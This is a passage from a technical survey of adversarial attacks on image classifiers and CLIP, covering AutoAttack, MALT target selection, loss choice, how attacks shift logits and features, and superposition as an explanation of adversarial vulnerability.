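No objective computed from the logits helps when the gradients are misleading. For one defence with a discontinuous network, targeted DLR left 32.34% of images correctly classified, while an attack that makes random changes without using gradients left only 20.44%.

### AutoAttack as the standard test

For this reason, AutoAttack combines four methods: APGD on cross-entropy; APGD on targeted DLR with the nine highest-scoring wrong classes; FAB, a targeted search for minimal perturbations; and the gradient-free Square Attack. When Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models in 2020, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. AutoAttack is still the standard test, normally run on the RobustBench models and budgets described earlier.

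*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent comparison on three ResNet-18 networks. It uses the usual ℓ∞ budgets, which are the same for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59% | 58.39% | 57.61% | 55.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45% | 33.55% | 28.85% | 27.68% |
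| ImageNet | 52.92% | 29.36% | 27.34% | 25.26% |

The choice of objective still changes the measured accuracy here by up to 5 points, far less than it did for the broken defences of 2020. The full set of attacks took 104 minutes on the CIFAR-10 network. A separate attack on the prediction margin took 2 minutes and gave an accuracy within half a point of the full set's result.

Much current work tries to reduce the computation these attacks need. *Less is more* reports that shorter sequences of AutoAttack's components often do about as well as the complete set. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) start an untargeted attack with cross-entropy and then switch to DLR, making it almost as effective as the targeted version, which takes more computation. A plausible reason is that cross-entropy first raises the logits of all the likely wrong classes, and DLR then focuses on the one whose logit is closest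 to the true class's.

### Choosing target classes with MALT

AutoAttack's targeted attacks try the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. On ImageNet this leaves 990 untried, and the class with the nearest boundary may be among them, since, as in the linear example, it need not be the runner-up. MALT, the method of Melamed and colleagues, changes only how the attacker picks the nine:

1. Take the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits.
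2. For each, compute the gradient of its logit at the unaltered image.
3. Divide the predicted class's lead over it by the gradient gap between the two logits.
4. Run APGD with the targeted DLR loss on the nine classes with the smallest ratios, stopping at the first success.

In a deep network, the ratio only estimates the distance to each boundary, and the estimate is useful to the extent that the gradients' lengths stay roughly constant within the perturbation budget. On one ImageNet photograph that AutoAttack failed to cause the model to misclassify, the target class that worked ranked only 52nd by logit.

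Melamed and colleagues tested MALT on four defended CIFAR-100 models and five defended ImageNet models. MALT fooled the models on every image on which AutoAttack succeeded, and on eight of the nine models it fooled them on a few more, a gain of at most 0.07 percentage points. It was about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and about three and a half times as fast on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack succeeds on more images in its early stages and doesn't need to run the later stages on them.

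MALT is faster than AutoAttack mostly because it runs fewer attacks. For an image that resists every attack, AutoAttack needs 9,727 passes through the network, 5,000 of them for Square Attack, while MALT needs 1,900. Better targeting lets MALT omit the other attacks without succeeding on fewer images. On one ImageNet model, APGD with the nine highest logits as targets left 59.94% of images correctly classified, making it slightly weaker than AutoAttack, which left 59.90%. The same attack with MALT's targets left 59.84%. Changing the objective had a larger effect on this model than changing the targets, since replacing DLR with cross-entropy left 60.52%. Considering all 1,000 classes instead of 100 did not change the result.

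These comparisons cover defended models for which AutoAttack was already a good test. They do not show that MALT could replace AutoAttack in testing a new defence with misleading gradients, where Square Attack has been most valuable.

### Raising one logit to fool another network

An attacker who cannot see inside a network can compute a perturbation on a different one, the surrogate, and try it on the original. A perturbation that barely crosses the surrogate's decision boundary may not transfer, because the two networks have different boundaries. Carlini and Wagner tested this with two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data. As they increased the required margin κ from 0 to 20, the share of adversarial images that transferred rose steadily, then levelled off near 100%.

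Targeted transfer, in which the second network must also predict the chosen class, was considered very difficult. The best methods trained extra models for each target class on additional data. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that simple attacks did surprisingly well without extra models or data. They replaced the cross-entropy loss with −z_t, the negative of the target's logit, and ran the attack for longer.

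The reason is again saturation, this time late in the attack. A targeted attack that minimises −log p_t raises the target's logit with weight 1 − p_t. This weight is close to 1 at the start, but falls to 0.01 when the target's probability reaches 0.99, and to 0.00005 when the target's logit exceeds that of a single rival by 10. The gradient therefore shrinks once the attack has fooled the surrogate, although a perturbation needs to go further to transfer. Minimising −z_t instead keeps the weight at 1 throughout. Sign steps stay the same size as the gradient shrinks, and their direction is unaffected until rounding errors matter. But many transfer attacks also add up the gradients from earlier steps, and unless the attacker rescales each gradient first, the small later ones barely affect the sum.

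Zhao, Liu and Larson argue that researchers had missed this because they usually stopped the attack after a few steps, before it converged. However, a perturbation that raises every logit by 5 improves the objective −z_t by 5 without changing any prediction. The objective is therefore a risky choice for measuring the robust accuracy of a network that the attacker can inspect.

### Higher loss does not mean more errors

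An attack that maximises cross-entropy perfectly can still miss an error. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Suppose a network has ten classes and the budget allows two perturbations. The first makes all ten classes almost equally likely, with the true class just ahead at 0.101. The second gives the true class 0.49 and one rival 0.51. Only the second causes an error, but its loss is 0.71, compared with 2.29 for the first. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first and concludes that the image is safe. More classes widen the gap, since the first loss can approach log K for K classes, or 6.9 for 1,000 classes. This problem does not arise with two classes, because the prediction is then wrong exactly when the loss exceeds log 2.

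The margin objective ranks the two perturbations correctly. Robey and colleagues prove that maximising z_j − z_y over all rivals j and all allowed perturbations finds an error whenever one exists. The proof assumes nothing about the network, because an error means that one of these differences is positive. But the guarantee applies only to the true maximum, and gradient steps may stop at a lower local maximum. Their attack searches separately for every rival and keeps the best result. It matched AutoAttack on defended CIFAR-10 models, where it needs nine searches per image, but it would need 999 per image on ImageNet.

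Averaging over a test set creates another mismatch, which also affects the margin objective. Suppose two models are attacked on the same ten test images, and only one wrong class contributes noticeably to the loss on each image. Model A still classifies all ten correctly, each with a margin of 0.1, for an average cross-entropy of 0.64. Model B classifies nine correctly with a margin of 10 and misclassifies the tenth with a margin of −1, so its average cross-entropy is lower, at 0.13, even though its error rate is higher.

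Le and colleagues compare the highest average loss that an attacker can cause with the highest error rate. They prove that the two rank every pair of models in the same order, for every data set and budget, only if the loss takes one value on all correct predictions of a class and a higher value on all errors on that class, with the same difference between the two values for every class. Cross-entropy, the margin and DLR do not meet this condition because they vary among correct predictions. For each of these three losses, Le and colleagues also construct cases in which a model with nearly 100% robust error has a lower worst-case loss than a model with no robust error.

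The theorems cover attackers who can share one budget across the whole test set. These attackers can raise the average loss by making existing errors worse. With one rival class, lowering an image's margin from −1 to −3 adds 1.74 to its cross-entropy, while lowering another's from 1 to −1 adds 1.00, even though only the second change creates a new error. The theorems also cover the standard test, which gives each image its own budget, so an attacker cannot shift budget from one image to another.

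These results show that accuracy under attack and cross-entropy can conflict, but give little indication of how often they do. Le and colleagues compared one network with eight others on the CIFAR-10 test set, and point to one of the eight that had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the first. Their more extreme examples use single images they selected to show the conflict. An evaluator can use any of these losses to search for perturbations, provided the final score counts errors, as AutoAttack's does.

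## What attacks do to logits and features in deep networks

An attack's objective determines which logits it targets, but how far those logits move and how the features behind them change depend on the network. In 2023, Su and colleagues measured these features in unusual detail. They trained two convolutional networks, a VGG11 and a ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, long enough for the training features to collapse onto their class means. They then attacked the training images with ten untargeted PGD steps of size 2/255 within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The attack reduced the networks' accuracy on these images from 100% to 0%.

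### From one class mean to another

When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by their true labels, they found that the features of a class no longer gathered around a common mean and the class means no longer formed a simplex. They also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to every colour value, so that its typical ℓ2 length was about equal to the maximum the attack could reach within its budget. With this noise, the measures of collapse were almost the same as for clean images. The features are therefore much more sensitive to the direction of a perturbation than to its size.

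Grouping the attacked images by their new predicted labels partly restores the structure. For example, the average feature vector of images misclassified as dogs points in nearly the same direction as the average for real dogs. Su and colleagues call this cluster leaping. They describe the angle between the two averages as very small, comparing 11.4 degrees with the 96.4 degrees between clean class means on CIFAR-10. The averages differ in length, however. In a collapsed network each class vector points along its class mean, so a shorter average means a lower winning logit, and the attack produces more decisive errors for some wrong classes than for others.

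An untargeted attack also sends many images to some classes and few to others, and on CIFAR-100 a class may receive none. The simplex is defined for classes of equal size, so Su and colleagues repeated the experiment with targeted attacks that pushed each class towards the next one and the last class towards the first. Every attack succeeded. The averages now had nearly equal angles between them and lined up with the class vectors, but their lengths still differed. Individual features stayed spread out, so those of a single attacked image may lie well away from the direction of its new class. The experiment used training images. Test features are much less collapsed even before an attack, so any leap between classes there starts and ends in looser clusters.

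### Why the loss does not require a leap

The untargeted attack's only objective is to make the true class less probable. Su and colleagues point out that a successful attack should turn the features away from the true class vector, but that it is not obvious in advance that the features should line up with a wrong class vector.

For example, suppose ten classes have collapsed completely, with class vectors of length 1 and no biases, and an attacker could put a feature vector of length 10 anywhere in feature space.

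| Direction of the features | True logit | Highest wrong logit | Cross-entropy | Angle to nearest wrong class mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along a wrong class mean | −1.1 | 10 | 11.1 | 0° |
| Directly opposite the true class mean | −10 | 1.1 (all nine tie) | 13.3 | 84° |
| Parallel to the line from the true mean to a wrong one | −7.5 | 7.5 | 14.9 | 42° |

All three positions produce an error or a tie among wrong classes, but the wrong class mean has the lowest loss, so an attacker who could choose the features freely would choose a different position. The small angles in the experiment must therefore come from the feature extractor, which presumably can produce few strong responses to an image other than those it learned for real classes.

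### Where in the network the damage appears

Su and colleagues also looked at the layers before the last one. They averaged the output of each block of layers over the training images of each class, then classified images by the nearest average. In the early layers, the attacked images clustered about as well as the clean ones. Nearest-mean classifiers built on those layers labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly in both the training and the test set, even though the attack had reduced the full network's accuracy to zero. This advantage disappeared in the later layers.

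This fits the idea that a perturbation starts small and grows as it passes through the network. It is only weak evidence that early layers are robust, because the attack targeted the full network rather than the nearest-mean classifiers. An attack designed for an early layer would probably do better. The 40% also exceeds the corresponding figure for adversarially trained networks, but this comparison doesn't show much either, because the perturbations for those networks came from attacks on a different model, as Su and colleagues acknowledge.

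Under adversarial training, the angle between the clean and perturbed class means at the last layer grew early on, once the network had learned clusters that an attack could disrupt. It then shrank almost to zero, so the two sets of means formed the same simplex. Perturbed features remained more spread out around the shared means than clean ones. A nearest-mean classifier therefore resists the attack on the training images. On test images, however, robust accuracy was below 40% and the perturbed features formed no simplex, so much of this geometry reflects how closely the network had fitted its training set.

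Robustness does not require the aligned simplices either. Networks trained with TRADES also fitted the training data, but their features never approached a simplex. Their measures of collapse stayed about ten times further from zero than those of adversarially trained networks, on both clean and perturbed images. The results were similar on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

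### Lowering the true logit or raising a rival's

A perturbation can close a logit margin of 10 by lowering the true logit by 10, raising a rival's by 10, or a combination of the two. Cross-entropy does not determine which happens, since its gradient with respect to the true logit is equal and opposite to the sum of its gradients with respect to the others. The findings of two 2019 studies on the logits of attacked images seem to conflict.

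Li, Xie and colleagues attacked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged the 1,000 logits of each (*Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits*, 2019). In most cases the average was higher after the attack. But Aigrain and Detyniecki found that attacked MNIST images had lower average logits than clean ones (*Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, 2019).

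| | Li and colleagues | Aigrain and Detyniecki |
|---|---|---|
| Data | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | MNIST, 10 classes |
| Network | Standard pretrained networks | Small convolutional network, 99.65% accurate |
| Attack | PGD, 10 steps of 2/255, ℓ∞ budget 16/255, random start | FGSM, BIM and DeepFool |
| Attacked images included | All | Only those the network misclassified |
| Average logit after attack | Usually higher | Lower |

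The stopping rule explains some of the variation within the MNIST study. The highest logit averaged 16.5 on clean images, 10.8 after BIM, 8.8 after FGSM and 3.4 after DeepFool. FGSM takes only one step. DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, where the top two logits are nearly equal, while BIM can continue raising the loss after the prediction has changed.

The stopping rule can't explain the disagreement between the studies, because BIM is almost the same attack as PGD and both normally run for a fixed number of steps. Aigrain and Detyniecki do not report their budgets or step counts, so a much weaker attack on MNIST could still explain it. But their results on a second network suggest that the data and the architecture matter too. When they compared random pairs of clean and BIM-attacked images, the clean image had the higher top softmax probability in 76.0% of pairs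 on MNIST, but in only 14.4% for a larger residual network on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network was usually more confident in its mistakes than in its answers on clean images.

The average logit is also a poor measure of how an attack changes the logits. It equals the average class vector multiplied by the features, plus the average bias, so it measures a component that all the logits share, which doesn't affect the softmax output. If the class vectors add up to zero, no attack can change the average. Otherwise, the effect depends on the number of classes. Lowering the true logit by 15 and leaving the rest unchanged reduces the average by 1.5 with ten classes and by 0.015 with 1,000, where the average mostly reflects classes that were never close to being predicted.

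Aigrain and Detyniecki suggest that an attacker finds it easier to lower the other logits than to raise the target's. That may be true of some networks, but the usual forms of FGSM and DeepFool have no chosen target, and an overall drop in logits does not show that the drop helped the attack. A top logit of 10.8 might have a larger lead over the next logit than a top logit of 16.5. Separating the two effects would require reporting how the true and winning logits change relative to the average logit, which neither study did. The safest reading is that attacks both raise the winning logit and lower the others, in proportions that depend on the network and on when the attack stops.

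The losing logits also retain information about the true class. Li and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units to recover the correct label from the 1,000 logits alone. PGD had reduced the image classifiers' accuracy almost to zero. The correction raised it to 3.74 percentage points below its clean value for a ResNet-50 and 6.01 below for a VGG-16. Li and colleagues attribute this recovery to a few fixed classes whose logits the attack tends to disturb regardless of the wrong prediction. The result shows that the perturbed logits contain a recognisable pattern, but it does not show that the combined system is secure, because the attacker did not know about the correction.

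### Growth that softmax hides

An attack that continues after the prediction has changed can raise the winning logit far above anything a normal image produces without visibly changing the probabilities. With two classes, logit margins of 20 and 200 both give a winning probability that rounds to exactly 1 in the usual 32-bit arithmetic.

In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) ran 100 steps of two targeted attacks, iterative FGSM and the Carlini and Wagner attack, on a ResNet-50. They recorded the highest logit and its probability at every step, averaged over 1,000 adversarial examples. Confidence reached 100% after a couple of steps, but the logit kept rising to the end. In one example, the network correctly classified a photograph of an arctic fox with 99% confidence. It classified three altered versions as "radio", all with 100%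 confidence, although their highest logits differed greatly.

The logit grew more under the Carlini and Wagner attack than under iterative FGSM. Ozbulak and colleagues attribute this to the sign function in iterative FGSM, which discards the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. Cross-entropy saturation may also contribute. They ran the Carlini and Wagner attack with κ = 40, whereas κ = 0 would have let it stop at the decision boundary. Changing κ alone can therefore make the winning logit's margin small or extreme on the same network.

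Ozbulak and colleagues used extreme logits to detect attacks. For each class, they set a threshold three interquartile ranges above the upper quartile of the winning logits of correctly classified training images. The threshold wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images in any of the five combinations of dataset and network they tested. The range above the threshold grew with image size, and the highest logit that an attack could produce was about 200 times higher on ImageNet than on MNIST. But an attacker who knows the threshold can easily stay below it, as they also note, so the absence of an extreme logit is only weak evidence that an image is clean.

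### Attacked similarities in CLIP

The measurements so far come from convolutional networks and date from 2023 or earlier. Researchers have since turned to CLIP, where each logit is a scaled cosine similarity between an image and a class's text, so the logit changes in proportion to the similarity. At CLIP's usual scale of 100, lowering the true class's similarity by 0.05 and raising a rival's by 0.05 reduces the margin by 10.

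Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, compared the similarity between ImageNet images and the text of their own class before and after an attack. The attack shifted the whole distribution of similarities markedly downwards. Projecting the attacked image embeddings onto a subspace built from the 256 main directions among the text embeddings restored the similarities to about their original level.

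Restoring an image's similarity to its true class does not necessarily correct the prediction. Suppose an attack adds a component to the image embedding that is orthogonal to every text embedding. The dot products stay the same but the image embedding gets longer, so every cosine similarity shrinks by the same factor. If the added component is as long as the original embedding, similarities of 0.30 for the true class and 0.25 for another class become 0.21 and 0.18. The true class still ranks first, so the attack causes no error, and projecting the component away restores both similarities without changing the prediction. The full method of Zhu and colleagues raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet images from 1.1% to 50.0%, but the projection contributed only about three points of that gain. Most of it came from comparing several altered views of each image with many descriptions of each class.

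A classifier makes an error when a wrong class scores higher than the true one. *CLIPure* (2025), a paper on cleaning attacked embeddings, ranks words by their similarity to an image. Clean images have a fairly stable pattern of similarities across the ranks, whereas attacked images have abnormally high similarity to the adversarial category at the top. Even an image of pure noise has a similarity of about 0.15 to most words. Together the two papers suggest that attacks on CLIP both lower the true class's similarity and raise a wrong class's. However, they measured the two changes in separate experiments and do not show which contributes more to the lost margin.

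How an attack changes logits and features depends partly on its objective. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) tests a CLIP defence against three kinds of attack. The first only minimises the image's similarity to the true class's text, so that similarity falls by design, and any rise in its similarity to other classes' text is a side effect. The second is a targeted attack. The third uses no labels or text and moves the image embedding as far as it can from its clean position.

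#### A test of objective and stopping rule

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that these choices affect what remains in the embedding after an attack, because it varies them on a single CLIP model. Its defence applies five flips and rotations to an image and measures how each one moves the embedding. The five movements point in similar directions for attacked images but are scattered for clean ones. When the directions agree closely enough, the defence shifts the embedding along their average to undo the attack. The defence's accuracy therefore roughly measures how much usable information about the true class remains in the perturbed embedding. The table gives averages over six datasets, with an attack budget of 4/255 unless stated otherwise.

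| Attack | Accuracy of undefended CLIP | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted PGD, ten steps | 0.03% | 81.4% |
| Untargeted PGD, budget 127.5/255 | 0.00% | 88.7% |
| Untargeted PGD, stopped at the first error | 0.03% | 54.1% |
| Label-free PGD | 10.0% | 37.5% |
| Targeted PGD | 0.2% | 35.4% |

Stopping the attack at the first error fooled CLIP just as often as running all ten steps, but left a perturbation that was much harder to undo. Perturbations from targeted attacks were even harder to undo. Su and Balogh explain that an untargeted attack pushes the embedding directly away from the true class and so reveals where that class was. Their results on a dataset of aircraft photographs support this. CLIP classified 20% of the clean images correctly, while the defence classified 50% of the attacked ones correctly. The attacker had used the true labels to compute the perturbations,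 so the defence could recover labels that CLIP had got wrong on the clean images. An attacker who took the defence into account reduced its average accuracy on a partly different set of six datasets from 76.7% to 7.2%, so the method is more useful for studying ordinary attacks than for protecting a model.

Attacked CLIP embeddings also respond unusually to random noise. Xing and colleagues added noise to 100 images from each of 16 datasets and measured how far the embeddings moved relative to their length. Under weak noise, attacked images moved less than clean ones, which Xing and colleagues call false stability. Under stronger noise, their movement increased disproportionately. The proposed explanation is that PGD follows the embedding's most sensitive direction, which random noise rarely matches. This is incomplete, because clean images also have a most sensitive direction that noise usually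 misses. Under weak noise, the average squared movement depends on the total sensitivity across all directions, so the attacked images' smaller movement implies that this total is lower for them. It is still unclear why PGD would produce images with lower total sensitivity.

#### Do newer architectures behave alike?

The CLIP models in these experiments use vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, instead of the convolutional networks of the earlier studies. Their accuracy collapses in the same way. Zhu and colleagues report the following results on ImageNet under PGD.

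| CLIP image encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 62.1% | 1.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.6% | 0.2% |
| ViT-L/14 (largest) | 73.9% | 2.5% |

It is less certain that the features move in the same way. In CLIP, image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space even without an attack, so an image can become most similar to the text "a photo of a truck" without coming close to the embeddings of real truck photographs. In a two-dimensional plot by Zhu and colleagues, the attacked image embeddings scatter rather than cluster. This need not contradict cluster leaping, which was measured in averages over many images and also showed a wide spread. But none of these CLIP studies grouped attacked images by their new label and compared the averages with those of real members of the class, as Su and colleagues did for VGG11 and ResNet18. Vision transformers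 clearly lose accuracy under attack too, but the leap from one class mean to another has so far been found only in convolutional networks trained to collapse.

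## Why small perturbations suffice in deep networks

An imperceptible change to an image can move its features from near one class mean to near another. In a linear classifier, small perturbations can suffice because tiny changes to many pixels add up and because a tilted boundary can lie very close to the data. Two recently proposed explanations are specific to deep networks. One is based on how a network fits many concepts into a limited number of dimensions, and the other on how much of image space it assigns to each class.

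### Superposition and interference

Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that a layer represents each concept, or feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in its output space. On this view, a feature vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually orthogonal directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can represent more than m features in such a space if each feature is absent from most inputs, which they call superposition. Because the features' directions are not all orthogonal, the presence of one feature changes the values the network computes for others. This interference stays small on ordinary inputs, which contain few features at once, but an attacker can combine features in ways that ordinary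 inputs do not.

Elhage and colleagues studied networks that compress a list of features with a matrix W and reconstruct it with Wᵀ. Without superposition, the first row of WᵀW is (1, 0, 0, …), so the first reconstructed value depends only on the first feature. With superposition, the row is more like (1, s, −s, s, …) for some small s. If s is 0.2 and 50 other features interfere, the row has length √(1 + 50 × 0.04), or about 1.73. A perturbation of a given ℓ2 size can then change the first reconstructed value by up to 73% more than it could without interference.

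In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, adversarial perturbations were limited to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition increased, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers were hesitant to say how much superposition matters for adversarial examples in practice, since there are good explanations that don't involve it.

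### A classifier with a bottleneck

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on a classifier simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input consists of numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero, that represent evidence for K classes. The true label is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input to m numbers, h = W_e x, and computes the logits z = W_d h, where the rows of W_d are the class vectors w_c. Since m is smaller than K, the class vectors cannot all be orthogonal. The same is true of many real classifiers, such as a ResNet-18 that computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 features.

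Because a rule determines the true label, one can recompute the label after an attack. Stevinson and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes the prediction but not the true label.

Suppose a network's input has three numbers, each measuring the evidence for one class, and the network compresses them into two dimensions. It uses the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71) for the three classes, both to compress the input and to compute the logits.

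| Evidence for classes 1, 2, 3 | Logits | True class | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.6, 0 | 0.50, 0.60, −0.07 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.57, 0.53, 0.03 | 2 | 1 |

The attacker moved the features slightly along the class 3 direction, and the prediction changed from class 2 to class 1. This happened because the class 3 direction points partly towards the class 1 direction and partly away from the class 2 direction, so the change raised the class 1 logit and lowered the class 2 logit. If the network had three dimensions and three orthogonal class directions, the same change would have raised only the class 3 logit.

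#### The best perturbation

A perturbation δ moves h by W_eδ, so it changes the lead of class k over class j by

(w_k − w_j)·W_eδ = [W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)]·δ

As in any linear classifier, the best ℓ2 perturbation points along the vector in brackets, so it is proportional to W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j). In the example, the best perturbation for raising the class 1 logit relative to the class 2 logit is proportional to (1, −1, 1.41), so it changes the evidence for class 3 the most.

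This formula holds with or without superposition, but superposition affects which input entries the best perturbation changes. With orthogonal directions, the attacker can only add evidence for k and remove evidence for j, and doing enough of that changes the true label too.

Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the perturbations that PGD found. Other researchers repeated the experiment in 2026 and also measured how closely random directions that fooled the model matched the formula.

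| Classes | Dimensions | Cosine with PGD, original | Cosine with PGD, replication | Cosine with successful random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The replicators attribute their higher figures to letting PGD continue after the prediction had changed. The close match is not very surprising, because each logit's gradient is the same everywhere in a linear network, which makes PGD's search easy. In the replication, targeted attacks also matched the formula when the model had one dimension per class, although they then failed to change the prediction. The match therefore shows that PGD solves the attacker's problem well, but showing that superposition makes the model fragile requires a different experiment.

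#### More classes per dimension

For that experiment, Stevinson and colleagues varied the number of classes per dimension, K/m, and measured robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

| K/m | m = 2, original | m = 2, replication | m = 5, original | m = 5, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

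Both groups found that robust accuracy falls steadily as the classes become more crowded, but their figures differ by up to 19 points. The replicators trained for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, which they think made their two-dimensional models more robust. They also ran PGD with random starts, larger steps and five restarts. They say the paper describes this stronger attack but the released code lacks it. The difference in attacks would explain most of the replicators' lower figures for five dimensions.

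Adding classes also gives the attacker more rivals to choose from, which might by itself lower robust accuracy. As a partial check, the table shows a robust accuracy of 11.1% for eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% for ten classes in five dimensions. In the replication, the figures were 18.7% and 70.5%. Crowding therefore matters far more than the number of classes in this model.

### Shared geometry and transfer

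Interference may also explain why a perturbation computed on one network can fool another. Suppose a second network's directions are a rotated copy of the first's, so its matrices are QW_e and W_dQᵀ for some rotation Q. The rotation cancels in W_eᵀQᵀQ(w_k − w_j), so the two networks have the same best perturbation. A perturbation can therefore transfer between networks with different feature vectors, as long as the vectors' lengths and the angles between them are the same.

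Stevinson and colleagues tested this by varying which classes tend to have evidence at the same time. They trained ten networks from different random starts on each kind of data and compared all 45 pairs. When the evidence for each class was independent, the networks arranged their class directions differently from one another and 5% of attacks transferred. Linking the classes in pairs raised the transfer rate to 33%. When the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours often appeared together, nearly every network learned the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

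The replication found the same trend, although its figures differed for the paired and cyclic data. To explain how the arrangements form, Stevinson and colleagues suggest that classes which often appear together take up directions that interfere as little as possible. However, the replicators saw this only when the network had spare dimensions. In tighter bottlenecks, these classes moved towards each other and eventually shared one direction.

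If two networks' features differ by a rotation, an attack made directly on one network's features would not carry over to the other, because the same movement in feature space has a different effect in each network. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks on the internal representations of image classifiers fooled the original network as effectively as ordinary attacks did, but failed to transfer. In models that combine vision and language, such attacks could transfer when the internal geometries were similar enough. These results fit the rotation argument, but they do not show that shared geometry is why ordinary pixel attacks transfer, since networks trained on similar images could also have learned to use the same visual patterns.

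Stevinson and colleagues compared the geometries of image classifiers but measured transfer rates only in the toy model. In vision transformers trained only on CIFAR-10, the class vectors had a consistent arrangement, with cats near dogs. When training started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, the class vectors were evenly spaced, in an order that varied between runs. If the account is right, adversarial perturbations should transfer poorly between these pretrained networks, and measuring that transfer would be a good test.

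### Does changing superposition change robustness?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition affects adversarial vulnerability and vice versa, using networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased both superposition and vulnerability, except that vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition for features of the same rarity. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the feature directions seems to matter as well as their number.

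Making features rarer also changes the data, which complicates the first comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should, if anything, hide the effect, because an attacker has fewer active features to exploit.

In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because they had no way to set a network's level of superposition. They fitted sparse autoencoders to ResNet18 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet at several strengths. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's output as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. With the same number of directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the outputs of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. They could not think of another explanation, but adversarial training may make a layer's outputs vary along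 fewer directions overall, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not those directions overlap.

In ResNet18, images attacked with PGD also activated more directions in the last stage, an average of 351 compared with 126 for clean images. This would be expected if attacks exploit interference. It may also be partly because an autoencoder fitted to ordinary images needs more directions to describe the unusual outputs for attacked images.

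*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) contradicts the simple version of the hypothesis. It also uses sparse autoencoders, in this case to estimate how many features a network uses before and after adversarial training. The number fell by up to 60% for some ten-class tasks but rose by up to 100% for two-class tasks. Small networks tended to lose features and large ones to gain them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the deep layers ended up with as many as four times their original number. A network can therefore become more robust while the layers closest to its logits become more crowded. The estimates depend on the autoencoder's settings, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size.

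### Class vectors in vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues then looked for signs of interference in vision transformers trained on photographs. They inserted a bottleneck of m dimensions just before the logits and attacked with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. For each successful attack from class s to class t, they computed two numbers for every other class c:

- r_c = w_c·(w_t − w_s), the effect on class c's logit of moving the features straight from s towards t
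- a_c = ∇ₓz_c·δ, the effect of the actual perturbation on the same logit, estimated from its gradient

They then correlated the two lists, leaving out s and t because the attack's goal already determines their signs. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10. The accuracies under attack come from a separate evaluation, in which clean accuracy differed by at most about one point.

| Dimensions | Clean accuracy | Average absolute cosine between class vectors | Correlation | Accuracy under attack |
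|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 | 11.5% |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 | 13.8% |

With two dimensions, the attack's side effects on other classes closely follow the geometry of the class vectors. For example, an attack that changes the prediction from truck to car also lowers the logit for horse and raises the logit for ship. A ResNet-50 with the same bottleneck reached 94.5% clean accuracy and still had a correlation of 0.80, so the low clean accuracy in this setting does not explain the pattern. On CIFAR-100, the correlation in vision transformers fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

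#### How much is algebra?

Some of this correlation is unavoidable. Every logit is a dot product with the same bottleneck features, so the chain rule gives ∇ₓz_c = Jᵀw_c, where the matrix J contains the derivatives of those features with respect to the pixels. Therefore

a_c = w_c·(Jδ)

Both lists consist of dot products with the same class vectors. One uses w_t − w_s, and the other uses Jδ, the first-order change in the features.

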